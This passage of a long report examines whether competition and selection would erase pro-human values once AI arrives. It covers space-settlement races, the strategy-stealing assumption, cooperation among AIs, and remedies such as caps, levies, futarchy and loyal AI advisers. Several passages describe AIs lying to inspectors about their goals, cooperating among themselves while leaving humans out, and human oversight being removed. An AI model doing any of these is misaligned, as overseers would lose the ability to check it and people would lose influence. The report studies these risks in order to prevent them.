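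Suppose 10 of 100 couples belong to a religious group and have four children each, while the other 90 have one each. The next generation has 130 people, and 40 of them, or 31%, come from the religious group. If the state also produces and raises 70 children to keep the population at 200, the religious group's share falls to 20%, and the children the state raises make up 35%. In a country with South Korea's fertility of 0.7 children per woman, the state would have to supply about two-thirds of all children to keep the population steady.

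Selection would still act, but mainly on states. A government whose nurseries produced loyal and capable citizens might outlast one whose nurseries did not, and governments could copy a rival's successful curriculum within a few years. This process would favour affection between parents and children only if children raised with affection also served the state better. The Romanian evidence suggests they would, since neglected children did badly. That gives states more reason to provide basic care than to preserve any particular family's faith or language.

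A government that controlled births could also choose among embryos. Its population would be domesticated by the standard that Boudry and Friederich apply to animals. Willy and Faria warn that nobody knows which traits make a society work well, since a taste for risk, for example, may help one person succeed but make a group less cohesive. The government might instead select for obedience, which is easier to define and convenient for those in power.

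Individuals could do this as well as states. Willy and Faria point out that a billionaire could use artificial wombs to have any number of children. One parent's values could then reach thousands of people, if the children accepted them. A law that made one or two people legally responsible for each child, and limited how many children anyone could take on, would keep most of the present tie between parents and children, even for children born from artificial wombs.

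The strongest limit on states producing children may be the twenty years a child takes to grow up. If a state began producing children in 2040 because it was short of workers, the first of them would start work around 2060. If digital workers became available before then, the state could make as many as it could afford to run, and it would have created a generation of children for jobs that no longer existed.

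## Settling space: whether values that favour growth defeat others

A population of digital minds that had filled the earth could keep growing only by leaving it. Software would survive a long journey more easily than people would, and a probe that could build copies of itself from local material could settle one star after another. No one knows whether this will ever happen, but it is a useful test case. If values that seek only growth defeat all others, they should do so here, because settlers racing to empty stars would have no customers, voters or workers to keep happy, and whoever arrived first could use everything there.

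In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether values that favour growth would defeat others. He uses "goodness" to mean things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. All of these take resources, so a competitor willing to give them up might have more left to use for winning.

### Human labour and human values

In the long run, Carlsmith expects machines to beat people at almost every kind of work. He isn't reassured by the idea that people will always want human priests and poets, since those people would still need money to hire them. But human values could keep their influence even if human labour lost its economic value. If parents who love their children replaced a human guard with a machine, their love would still determine whom the machine protected. AIs could likewise defend territory and earn money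 for people, who would then spend it on whatever they cared about.

Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that values separate so neatly from the minds that hold them. The picture also assumes that people have solved what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to make AIs pursue the goals people choose. He sets that problem aside to ask whether good values would still lose if everyone's AIs did exactly what their owners wanted.

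### A race that every party would rather stop

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes how a race to settle space could leave everyone worse off than if they had all held back. In this scenario, settlers send small craft, which Hanson calls seeds, to stars and other places with useful material. A seed that arrives safely grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star from far away, so it belongs to whoever gets there first.

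After many generations, the settlers at the front are the descendants of those who moved fastest. The number of new colonies that each colony founds there is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. Suppose a colony waits until it can afford a million seeds, and one in a thousand arrives. It founds a thousand new colonies. A neighbour could leave earlier, when it could afford only a thousand seeds, and still found one. The neighbour's descendants would gain a little ground in every generation until they made up the whole front. Hanson therefore concludes that, at the front, an average of only one seed from each colony survives to found another. All the growth at each star goes into replacing seeds that die on the way.

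A simpler contest shows how much the parties lose by racing. Suppose two parties each own 100 units of resources and compete for a region worth 200. Each wins a share of the region equal to its share of the total spending on the race. If one spends 50, the other does best by spending 50 too. They split the region evenly and end up with 150 units each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, they would have had 200 each.

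Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such races because nobody wants the waste, and better technology may make agreements easier to keep. Hanson (2008) also thinks the kinds of settler that prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

An agreement would probably have to come early. Hanson's 1998 model assumes that settlers have different preferences and that selection determines which remain at the front. After enough generations, the leading settlers might enjoy racing for its own sake and not want to stop. They would also be hard to police, because enforcers would have to catch probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

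### Copying a rival's strategy

Good values might be a disadvantage even without a wasteful race, though Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out the premise that they are not. Christiano supposes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes win by adopting an opponent's strategy.

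The usual illustration is a contest between someone who wants happy people and an AI that wants paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences, so they can behave identically until the contest is over. Each side's share of the future therefore depends on what it started with, and selection does not favour the AI's values over the person's.

Christiano uses the assumption as a premise for other arguments and regards making it true as a research goal. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will fall behind one that doesn't. Christiano replies that the owner can give a broad instruction, such as to gain resources and keep them under the owner's control, and leave the methods to the AI. But he worries that people may hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seems a good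 idea at the time, so that good values could lose influence without being defeated.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a party with locust-like values, which wants to grow and consume resources for their own sake. Unlike a party that wants paperclips, it doesn't need to save any material to make something else, so it might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No agreement can prevent this, because the party values burning the resources in itself.

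In the contest above, a locust would spend all 100 of its units. The other party does best by spending about 41, which wins it 29% of the region and leaves it with 117 units in total. If it copied the locust, it would win half the region but end up with only 100 units, 17 fewer to use for what it values.

### Other ways the assumption could fail

Carlsmith lists several less extreme ways in which good values might be a handicap. Someone with moral constraints may refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when rivals do. The most effective strategy may also cause suffering or require tyranny, which someone with good values would count as a loss even if they won. Carlsmith notes that free societies have done well for about a century, but this is a small sample of possible political systems.

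Some strategies raise a party's chance of winning but risk destroying everything. Suppose two rivals each have a 50% chance of winning, and one can take a shortcut that raises its own chance to 70% and cuts its rival's to 10%, with a 20% chance that everyone loses everything. A party that cares only about its own victory takes the shortcut. A party that thinks its rival's victory would be two-thirds as good as its own could also take it, but does better by refusing, because it values refusing at 0.83 of a victory and the shortcut at 0.77.

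Protecting human beings is another handicap. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and a rival could threaten them to extract concessions. A party without such fragile members would not be vulnerable to these threats.

Indifference to value change could also be an advantage. A party that wants its descendants to share its values has to use resources to check and correct them, while an indifferent party doesn't. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the example of Alpha Centauri, which is more than four light years away, so a mind that settled it from our solar system would have to let its probes make their own decisions. If it expected them to drift too far from its values, it would have no reason to send them. A rival that didn't care about drift would send its probes anyway and take the star.

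Reflecting less could be an advantage for a similar reason. Carlsmith imagines a party that adopts a strategy involving a great deal of suffering without ever stopping to think about it. The party might have rejected the strategy on reflection, but skipping that step could put it far ahead. Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion, whether or not they are better.

Carlsmith concedes that he can choose any rival he likes in these examples. It would be surprising if good values could match every conceivable competitor, and a locust matters only if somebody creates one or selection produces it. Selection could do so in small steps. A party that came to value growth slightly more for its own sake might gain slightly on the others, and its successors might value growth even more.

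### How far a small advantage goes

Whether a slight advantage leads to dominance depends on what limits growth. Suppose resources return 10% a year. One party reinvests everything and grows at 10% a year, while another reinvests 90%, spends the rest on living well, and grows at 9%. By the formula for two competing groups in the opening section, the ratio of the first party's resources to the second's grows by a factor of 2.7 in a century and about 22,000 in a millennium. By then the second party has also grown enormously, but it owns a tiny share of the total.

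Growth at 10% a year couldn't continue for a millennium if it required more material. One kilogram would become several times the mass of the Milky Way, which even light takes about 100,000 years to cross. Once settlers had learned to use material as well as possible, they could grow only as fast as they reached more of it.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, examines growth limited by travel. He assumes that owners can defend what they have claimed. If two groups leave the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can send the same number of probes to the same targets at a higher speed, and it arrives first everywhere. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them, the probes can reach a speed of

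c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Suppose the poorer group turns half its resources into probes, which then travel at 87% of the speed of light. A group with twice the resources can build the same fleet with a quarter of what it has, and its probes travel at 97%. They reach a star 1,000 light years away about 120 years sooner. If the fractions were 10% and 5%, the lead would shrink to about four years, but the richer group would still claim every star.

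A century of reinvestment before launch could therefore matter far more than a century afterwards. If two groups on earth began with equal resources, the thriftier one in the first example would have 2.7 times as much after a hundred years, which could be enough to win everything beyond the solar system.

Sandberg suggests that the poorer group could still send a few very fast probes to the best targets, or launch early in secret. The richer group could respond to the first plan if it found out in time. Dust also limits how fast any group's probes can travel, because hitting a grain at close to the speed of light can destroy a probe. If both groups reached that limit, extra resources would no longer make their probes faster.

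The result changes if the parties start in different places. Suppose they are a distance D apart and one is faster by a small fraction g. The slower party still arrives first everywhere within a sphere of radius about D/(2g), which includes its starting point. Sandberg estimates that no one can ever reach anything more than about 16 billion light years away, because the expansion of the universe carries it away too quickly. Apart from this limit, the table treats space as fixed.

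| Distance apart at the start | Difference in speed | Radius of the slower party's region | Its share of everything within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1% | 500 light years | almost none |
| 10 light years | one part in a billion | 5 billion light years | about 3% |
| 10 light years | one part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | almost half |
| 1 billion light years | 1% | 50 billion light years | a little under half |

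Two civilisations in distant galaxies would each keep most of what lay near them, even if one cared only about growth. Rivals from Earth would all start in the same solar system, so for each to get a share, they would have to travel at almost exactly the same speed or agree how to divide the stars before anyone left.

### Waiting to spend and defending what one has

A party that wants to use resources for people's welfare can delay doing so. In the first example, the party that spends 10% could instead reinvest everything for a thousand years and keep its original share. Settlers could travel as fast as any rival until no unclaimed stars remained within reach, and then start building good lives. The instruction to do this would add almost nothing to a probe's weight, and engineers could store several copies of it to catch errors.

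Waiting also makes the locusts' willingness to burn resources less of an advantage. Seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies beyond half its radius, so a patient party could burn everything within that distance to keep up with the locusts and still have most of its territory left. It would have no reason to burn the last galaxies it reached, because it would have nowhere further to go.

Long journeys would help too, because they give selection fewer chances to act. Sandberg points out that the settlers in Hanson's model make short trips over many generations. If probes could travel directly from one galaxy to another, the whole process might take only a few generations.

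Patience is easiest for someone who cares about total welfare in the distant future. People alive today need food now, and parents who put off having children for a thousand years would have given up much of what they valued. But looking after people would take only a small share of resources once the economy extended beyond the earth. The earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so a group that could use all of the sun's light could leave the earth's share to people and hardly slow its own growth.

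A slower-growing party, like a small country beside a larger one, can survive if it can defend what it has. Sandberg argues that an owner could destroy its resources before an invader captured them, so the invader would use up more resources than it gained. He notes that this may not deter an invader with other goals, such as a locust that likes fighting or destruction.

A commenter on Carlsmith's post puts the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at about 80%. On that view, leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This is one person's guess, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about war in space. The same commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster that would spread through space and destroy everything in its path. If someone with few resources could set it off, strong defences at home would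 not protect anyone from it.

### Whether competition can create good values

In a talk in December 2025, Millidge argued that competition helped to create good values, which appear in the arguments so far mainly as a disadvantage. People evolved under the same harsh competition that supposedly destroys everything except the pursuit of growth, and they still came to value friendship, fairness and play.

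He also doubts that competition makes all the winners alike. Plankton compete fiercely in water that varies little across large areas, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. A locust that became common might face similar resistance, as other parties joined forces or found ways to exploit its weaknesses.

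Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone, so selection favours feelings and rules that sustain cooperation. Affection leads people to help friends who may later help them, and anger makes them punish cheats. Millidge sees moral rules such as the ban on stealing as shortcuts for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft.

A standard game theory model shows when cooperating is the better strategy. Suppose two parties gain 3 points each time they cooperate, and 1 point each when both cheat. A party that cheats a cooperative partner gains 5 points once, but the partner never cooperates with it again. Cheating therefore gains 2 extra points now and loses 2 at every later meeting, so it comes out ahead only if the chance of another meeting is below 50%. Probes flying apart at close to the speed of light might never meet again, so this kind of cooperation would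 be hard to sustain at the edge of settlement.

Cooperation also depends on the partner being able to fight back. If one party can take 5 points at every meeting whatever the other does, it has no selfish reason to settle for 3. Millidge accepts that the values he describes depend on roughly equal power, as well as good memories, gains from working together and limits on how much anyone can calculate.

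AIs may not meet these conditions. A few could become far more powerful than the rest, although a coalition might still restrain one that was stronger than any single rival. AIs might be able to read one another's internal states, which would prevent cheating but leave less need for trust. They could also merge instead of trading. If they could calculate exactly when to cheat, they might cooperate most of the time without any general principle against it.

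Several readers of Millidge's talk object that machines could cooperate with one another and still leave people out. One compares the machines to companies, which keep agreements and protect their reputations, but says a world containing only companies would be dead. Another points out that humans cooperate closely with one another, yet this has done little to protect cows and chickens, because the animals have almost nothing to bargain with. If AI took over most work, people could be in a similar position.

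Another reader doubts that strategic cooperation is worth much in itself, because someone who helps an ally only for their own benefit will betray the ally when the benefit ends, whereas a real friend values the other person for their own sake. In what appears to be his reply to the comments, Millidge agrees that competition doesn't always produce goodness. He maintains that it can, and did in human evolution, but says that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans.

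His argument weakens the claim that competition must destroy every value except growth. It is less reassuring about human welfare, because selection would favour concern for those who can return help or punish a betrayal. Concern for people who could do neither would have to come from existing values and survive without bringing any advantage.

### How bleak a world of locusts would be

Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world that selected for growth would be, and he regrets the word "locust" because it makes the inhabitants sound like pests. They would probably have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships, fight rivals and solve new problems, and they would keep learning. If any mind that can understand itself and its surroundings is conscious, such a world would contain a great deal of consciousness.

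Carlsmith is less confident about pleasure. He thinks some cooperation might survive because it is useful, but he doubts that kindness towards the weak would. The world might at least be varied, with many ways of life evolving and competing, instead of endless copies of one successful design. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find full of suffering.

An audience member suggests that competition can reward goodness, as when markets reward firms for serving their customers. Carlsmith replies that markets serve whoever has money, which might be machines that care nothing for conscious beings.

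Carlsmith concludes that good values face a problem that neither alignment nor voluntary cooperation would solve. He thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like values. Such limits also frighten him, because whoever enforced them might become a tyrant or halt learning and discovery. But he finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would be extremely bad, and he thinks that is reason enough not to simply let it run.

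## Proposals for keeping human welfare valued under competition

The limits on competition Carlsmith has in mind are one way to keep pro-human values from dying out. Other proposals are to share the wealth of fast-growing groups, keep cultures apart, or help people steer their institutions. The table compares the proposals by which part of selection each would change, who would have to agree, and how it could fail.

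| Proposal | What it changes | Who must agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on births, copying or expansion | How fast groups multiply | Every group able to multiply quickly | Someone cheats, or the enforcer becomes a tyrant |
| A levy on faster-growing wealth | How wealth builds up | The owners who pay, or a state that can make them | Owners hide their wealth or repeal the levy |
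| Aiming for enough instead of the most | What groups compete for | Every serious rival | A rival keeps growing |
| Markets that choose policy | Which policies a society adopts | Most of a large society | The chosen goal leaves out something people need |
| Many separate cultures | How norms and people move between groups | Each culture and its neighbours | One culture takes over, or people can't leave |
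| Loyal AI advisers | How well each person chooses | AI developers and governments | Sensible individual choices add up to a bad result |

### Limits on reproduction and expansion

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says he suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination. He compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government running the city could decide to protect the forest, but if the city grew house by house, somebody would eventually live next to the last trees and want the land for their own children. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replies that machines would have little reason to squeeze people off the earth, because it holds only a tiny share of the resources in space. Duvenaud answers that people would need someone to make a deal with, and a crowd of separate competitors can't promise anything as a group.

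An agreement could cap births, the copying of digital minds, or the settlement of new territory. The faster cheats could multiply, the more closely the agreement would have to be monitored. Suppose one member in a million ignores a cap while everyone else's numbers stay the same. By this report's own calculation, the cheats would need about 20 doublings to equal everyone else. Families that doubled in number every 22 years, like the Amish, would take 440 years, and an ordinary census would reveal them long before that. Digital minds that doubled every three months would take five years. A cap on births could therefore rely on public records, while a cap on copying would need frequent checks on almost every large computer.

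A ban on creating agents that seek growth for its own sake would be harder to enforce than a limit on copies. Inspectors can count copies, but to enforce this ban they would have to judge what an agent wants, and an agent could falsely claim to want growth only for safety. A more practical rule might forbid any agent to copy itself or launch a probe without permission, whatever its motives.

The main danger is that the enforcer could abuse its power. If it had access to every computer for inspections, it could also read everyone's messages and find its critics. It would need enough force to stop the strongest group, so no group could easily resist it. It might also ban any invention or movement that threatened its position, and if this went on long enough, society would stop learning.

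China's one-child policy shows both problems on a smaller scale. The government introduced it around 1980, and local officials enforced it with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Fertility dropped below replacement in the early 1990s. The government could have ended the cap at any time, but it did not let all couples have a second child until 2016, two decades after the cap had served its purpose. An agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would reduce this danger, but members who planned to race would then know when they could start.

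Wiblin suggests that rival powers could jointly design an AI to enforce their agreement. Each power could inspect the AI beforehand, and it would keep enforcing the agreement even if one of them later became much stronger. This would solve the trust problem only if inspection could show how the AI would behave for decades or centuries, and no current method can do that.

Duvenaud worries more about timing. People still have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. He expects coordination to improve while people's influence shrinks, so machines might reach a lasting agreement after people have lost their place in the negotiations. People would have more say in an early agreement, but they would understand less about what they were agreeing to.

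### A levy on faster growth

A society could also let some groups grow faster and pass part of their gains to everyone else. The following model is this report's own. Group B's wealth grows at a rate of g a year, and group A's grows D points faster. Each year A pays B a fraction t of its wealth, and B reinvests the money. The yearly changes are

A: (g + D − t)A

B: gB + tA

Let r be B's wealth divided by A's. The payments add t to this ratio each year, while A's remaining advantage in growth, D − t, shrinks it. The ratio therefore changes by

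t − (D − t)r

and settles at r = t/(D − t). B's share of total wealth is r/(1 + r), which simplifies to

t/D

If A grows 1 point faster and pays a levy of 0.5%, B ends up with half the total. The starting shares affect how long this takes but not the result. The ratio between A and B moves halfway to its final value every 140 years. If the levy is as large as the gap in growth, B's share keeps rising towards the whole.

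| A's advantage in growth, D | B's final share with a 0.5% levy | Levy that would leave B with half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 50% | 0.5% |
| 3 points | 17% | 1.5% |
| 10 points | 5% | 5% |
| 20 points | 2.5% | 10% |

If B spends the payments instead of reinvesting them, its share of ownership shrinks towards zero, but it still has an income. If A's wealth earns 5% a year, a yearly levy of 0.5% on it would give B a tenth of those earnings.

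All of this requires a levy that A can neither evade nor repeal. Owners who evade it would hold a growing share of A's wealth, because their wealth would grow t percentage points a year faster than that of owners who pay. Evaders who start with 1% of A's wealth would hold half of it after about 920 years under a levy of 0.5%, but after only 92 years under a levy of 5%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that limits on AI in general face the same problem, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They add that if only some countries accept the sacrifice, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power.

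Repealing the levy is most dangerous when the gap in growth is large. If A cancelled the levy in the first example, B would fall from half of the total to a third in about 70 years, which is enough time to win the levy back. With a gap of 20 percentage points, B would start with only 2.5% of the total and lose half of that in less than four years.

Shared ownership could serve the same purpose as a levy if everyone held shares in the companies that grew fastest. Duvenaud doubts that ownership is as secure as it looks. He says English landowners had political connections as well as land before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. At the time of the interview, investment rules kept ordinary savers from buying shares directly in private AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI, though nobody had planned to exclude them.

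He also expects some to argue that taking people's property is morally right. An acre of land that supports ten or a hundred people might instead run millions of digital minds, and defenders of those minds might call it criminally decadent to use the land for humans. A levy justified as fair could lose support for the same reason.

How B's members divide the money would also affect selection. Wiblin points out that if everyone received a basic income, large families would impose costs on everyone else, so the payments would probably come with limits on reproduction or on which new beings qualified. Duvenaud agrees, and fears that a badly designed rule would force everyone to have as many children as possible to keep their share.

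If payments go equally to each person, a couple's six children receive six payments in total, while an only child receives one. Inherited shares would avoid this. If each couple's two shares pass to their children, each of the six gets a third of a share and the only child gets two. Large families then receive no more in total than small ones, but their children start life poorer through no choice of their own.

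### Aiming for enough

Post-growth economists would change the goal of competition. Kate Raworth, for example, proposes that economies meet everyone's basic needs within environmental limits instead of trying to maximise output. Applied to AI, this would mean giving companies, governments and AI agents a target and having them stop seeking more once they reach it.

This would remove many reasons to neglect people. A firm satisfied with a 5% return does not need to dismiss its human inspectors to earn 6%. But a rival that earned 6% and reinvested it all would double in size relative to the first firm in about 70 years.

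How much is enough can also depend on how much rivals have. Suppose a country needs a tenth of its strongest rival's military power to deter an attack. If the rival doubles its power every 23 years, the country must double its own just as often, whatever its citizens want. The Amish can limit their technology partly because other people defend them. Sufficiency is therefore most plausible where defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, or where an agreement already limits everyone's growth.

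An agreement within one country could still help when people compete for rank and their efforts cancel out. If South Korean parents all spent less on private lessons, their children would keep their places in the ranking and the families would save money. The country could agree to this without first persuading its rivals.

### Hanson's cures for cultural drift

Hanson wants to repair selection among cultures. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, he suggests that people could reverse particular harmful trends, change the conditions under which cultures evolve, or hand the problem to a more capable form of government. In his poll, 28% of respondents preferred the first approach, 20% the second and 31% the third, while 21% thought nothing would work or chose none of them.

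Hanson's list of 32 trends to consider reversing includes longer schooling, later marriage and more leisure, as well as democracy, laws against racial discrimination and the abolition of slavery. He does not claim that all of these trends are harmful, and he asked people to judge which were likely to be maladaptive rather than which were bad.

Hanson lists several ways to change the conditions of cultural evolution. Poverty or war could return to premodern levels, economic growth could become much slower, or societies could revive the norms of successful cultures from before 1700. Societies could also come to treat cultural activists as villains. "All Capitalism" would let markets decide matters such as marriage, children and law, and "Malthusian AI" would let AIs on subsistence wages evolve their own cultures. "Fragment World" would divide humanity into dozens or more insular cultures that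 had little contact except trade.

Respondents to Hanson's polls rated All Capitalism and Fragment World highest overall on how desirable, helpful, easy and likely they were, and Malthusian AI lowest. These respondents are probably unusual, so their ratings are weak evidence of what most people would accept.

Fragment World does the most to stop one culture from absorbing the rest by persuasion. In the simulation of AI use by Zhong and colleagues, a slower but more varied group had time to succeed only when the boundaries between groups were strong. But barriers to communication do not stop armies, and if trade continued, a richer culture could still buy its neighbours' land. Governments would also have to restrict travel and communication for as long as the world was to stay fragmented, so many people would lose the freedom to leave.

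Hanson warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. His favourite solution is futarchy, a system in which voters choose a measure of success and the government uses betting markets to choose policies. Traders bet on what the measure would be with a proposed policy and without it. The government adopts the policy if they forecast a higher value with it, and traders get their money back on bets about the option it did not take.

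In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he proposes giving perhaps 30% of the weight to a long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as a million people living in space. The rest would go to things like peace, income, respect and leisure. Suppose traders expect a policy to raise the ordinary score by 2 points and lower the long-term score by 6. The total changes by

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4

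so the government rejects the policy. With a weight of 20% on the long-term goal, the total would rise by 0.4 and the government would adopt it. Hanson wants people to treat the long-term goal as sacred, because they might abandon an ordinary goal when it demanded sacrifices but take pride in suffering for a sacred one.

Hanson admits that futarchy might not be up to the task, since even experts have little idea how policy could change a culture at reasonable cost. After 25 years, futarchy has been tried only on a small scale. He would therefore practise on companies, using linked markets to forecast a firm's culture, policies and share price. Companies last less than 20 years in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and he blames this mostly on decaying cultures. A reader suggests another explanation, that firms reach the index partly through luck, which later runs out. If so, markets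 in corporate culture would have less to fix. Hanson's own figures are also discouraging, because two-thirds of big programmes to change a company's culture fail, even though chief executives have far more control over a firm than any government has over a society.

Futarchy has no built-in protection against one culture absorbing the rest. If conquering a neighbour brought forward the date when a million people lived in space, the market could favour conquest unless the measure gave enough weight to peace. If digital minds counted as people, a company might meet the goal by launching one computer that ran a million of them. Voters could add human welfare to the measure, but markets would then strongly favour policies that raised whatever the measure recorded and neglected everything else.

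### A world of many sovereign cultures

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, proposes a world of many self-governing societies that people can choose between. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought the best world would contain many different communities instead of a single perfect one. Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well cultures preserve their identity and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

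| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their identity | Isolated societies that people can't leave | Many cultures with free movement between them |
| Cultures lose their identity | Lasting stagnation | One culture absorbs the rest |

He wants strong identities and open borders, so he would turn the present system of states into something like a democratic world federation. People would have the right to leave any society, enter another or found a new one. He thinks charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws, come closest to this today. The federation would restrain cultures that tried to impose their values on others, and AI representatives of each culture would negotiate in a kind of parliament. He also points to the Internet Government, a digital democracy project that he describes as still at an early stage.

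A right to leave would protect people from cruel governments better than it would protect cultures from absorption. As the Amish and Haredi examples showed, a community with six children per couple can keep growing even if 40% of its children leave. Free entry would create another problem if digital minds counted as people, because a culture could send a million copies to a neighboring country and win its next election. Open borders would therefore need limits on copying. The right to leave would also need funding. A payment that each person kept receiving after moving abroad, funded by something like the levy above, would make leaving more realistic for people who could no longer earn a living.

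Containment depends on technology, and Ramsahoye wants defences against manipulation to be reliably stronger than the means of manipulation. If attack had the advantage, he writes, the other cultures would have to exclude an expansionist culture or even eliminate it. Giving a federation this power is frightening, particularly since its members would disagree about which religions or political movements were expansionist. He hopes that some expansionist cultures would accept a secure region of their own as better than nothing, but recognises that they might only pretend to accept this until they were strong enough to attack.

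Aaron Aggarwal's plan describes what it calls the symmetry problem. Filters and border controls that keep out a hostile ideology also trap people inside, silence critics and prevent a society from learning that others live better. Removing these controls lets people leave but also lets the ideology in. Solving this would require defences that block manipulation but not honest persuasion, and the plan leaves open whether anyone can build them.

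The right to leave could also become meaningless if, as Ramsahoye imagines, states use AI to produce members who share their values from the start and never want to leave. To prevent local tyranny, he would permit non-violent intervention against governments that deny people this right. This is a sensible exception to the rule that cultures do not interfere with each other, but somebody would have to decide when it applied, and they would face the same temptations as the enforcer of a cap.

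### Advisers, institutions and the missing plan

Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring how much influence people are losing. They suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AIs make, and how much popular culture people still create themselves. They also suggest using the complexity of laws to gauge whether citizens can understand them, though this measure would need care because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI.

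They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax income from AI at rising rates to support people and subsidise their participation in important work. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. More lasting remedies might include laws and scientific results that people can understand, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests as quickly as other machines operate.

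Strengthening one institution can weaken another. A government that restricted harmful AI-made culture would gain power over what citizens read and believe, which could weaken elections as a check on it. Giving citizens more direct control of the government would avoid this, but would leave policy more exposed to AI-made culture's influence on what they want.

Duvenaud calls loyal AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. They could warn people about manipulation, explain how to vote in their own long-term interest and notice when an institution had stopped serving them. If the strategy-stealing assumption held, the advisers would also let people compete as well as anyone else with the same resources. But he gives two reasons why good advice might not be enough.

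Everyone can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the approach of a world war. A small example shows how honest advice can lead to such an outcome. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 5 points by removing human oversight, but each removal does 10 points of damage, spread equally over all 100 firms. A firm that removes oversight gains 5 points and bears only 0.1 points of the damage it causes, so a loyal adviser recommends removal whatever the other firms do. If every firm follows this advice, each gains 5 points, loses 10 and ends up 5 points worse off.

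Advisers could make an agreement easier to design by drafting a contract that took effect only if all 100 firms signed. A firm that refused would then be 5 points worse off, so every adviser would recommend signing, but one stubborn or hostile firm could block the deal. A contract that needed only 90 signatures could still take effect if a few firms refused, but each firm would then prefer to be among the ten that stayed out, so agreements would still need to be enforced.

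Duvenaud's other reason is that governments and companies may not let people have fully loyal AIs. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should not help build a bomb. A government might extend that ban to helping organise an effective protest, and keep unrestricted AIs for itself. He thinks things could go well if everybody received a powerful AI on the same day and asked it what would be best for humanity. But he expects AI to spread gradually, roughly according to who already has power, and he expects people to use it mainly for their own interests.

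Researchers working on these remedies admit that their proposals fall short. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of human influence. In July 2025, Duvenaud helped organise a workshop on societies after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any kind of thinking. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he hoped it would make more people realise how little planning existed, but worried that it would instead suggest experts had the problem under control. Afterwards he said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests still matter.

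At the workshop, Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which states can settle into a stable pattern that preserves citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Something close to that condition may hold, because few countries can compete at the frontier of AI, but it would not hold if companies or breakaway groups became serious rivals.

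Jacob Steinhardt proposed creating large collections of examples in which AIs behave well, so that later models learn good behaviour from them, much as children learn from moral fables. Developers could test this with paired models, as suggested earlier for Sydney. Even if this worked, a company could still train the good behaviour away if customers paid more for something else. Richard Ngo suggested the bond between parents and children as a model for relations between beings of very unequal power. But parental care evolved over a long time, and developers would have to create an equivalent in AIs and protect it from competition.

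The organisers broadened the subject to culture, economics and governance for a second workshop in December 2025, with Millidge among the announced speakers.

### Whether human values should stay in charge

Some people think these proposals protect the wrong thing. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift*, Hanson hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures more freely than they let it shape their own. He worries that people might love AIs so much that they shield them from market pressure, or fear them so much that they bind them to human culture by law. A reader asks why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out.

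A more general argument for letting human values change appeals to moral progress. If people a thousand years ago had fixed their values for ever, we would regret it, so our descendants might regret our doing the same. Duvenaud calls this an optical illusion, because we measure progress by how closely the past resembles us, which makes earlier values look worse the further back we go. Future values could look just as wrong to us if they changed in a different direction, even though the people who held them would be pleased.

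His reply works less well where people changed their minds for reasons they already accepted. Many opponents of slavery, for example, appealed to Christian beliefs that slave owners also claimed to hold. Such a change looks more like correcting a mistake than drifting. Wiblin makes the related point that if moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, locking in our present views could preserve errors, just as locking in the science of the year 1000 would have done. Duvenaud answers that AI successors would not necessarily care about those facts, because competition by default selects for growth rather than for being right about morality.

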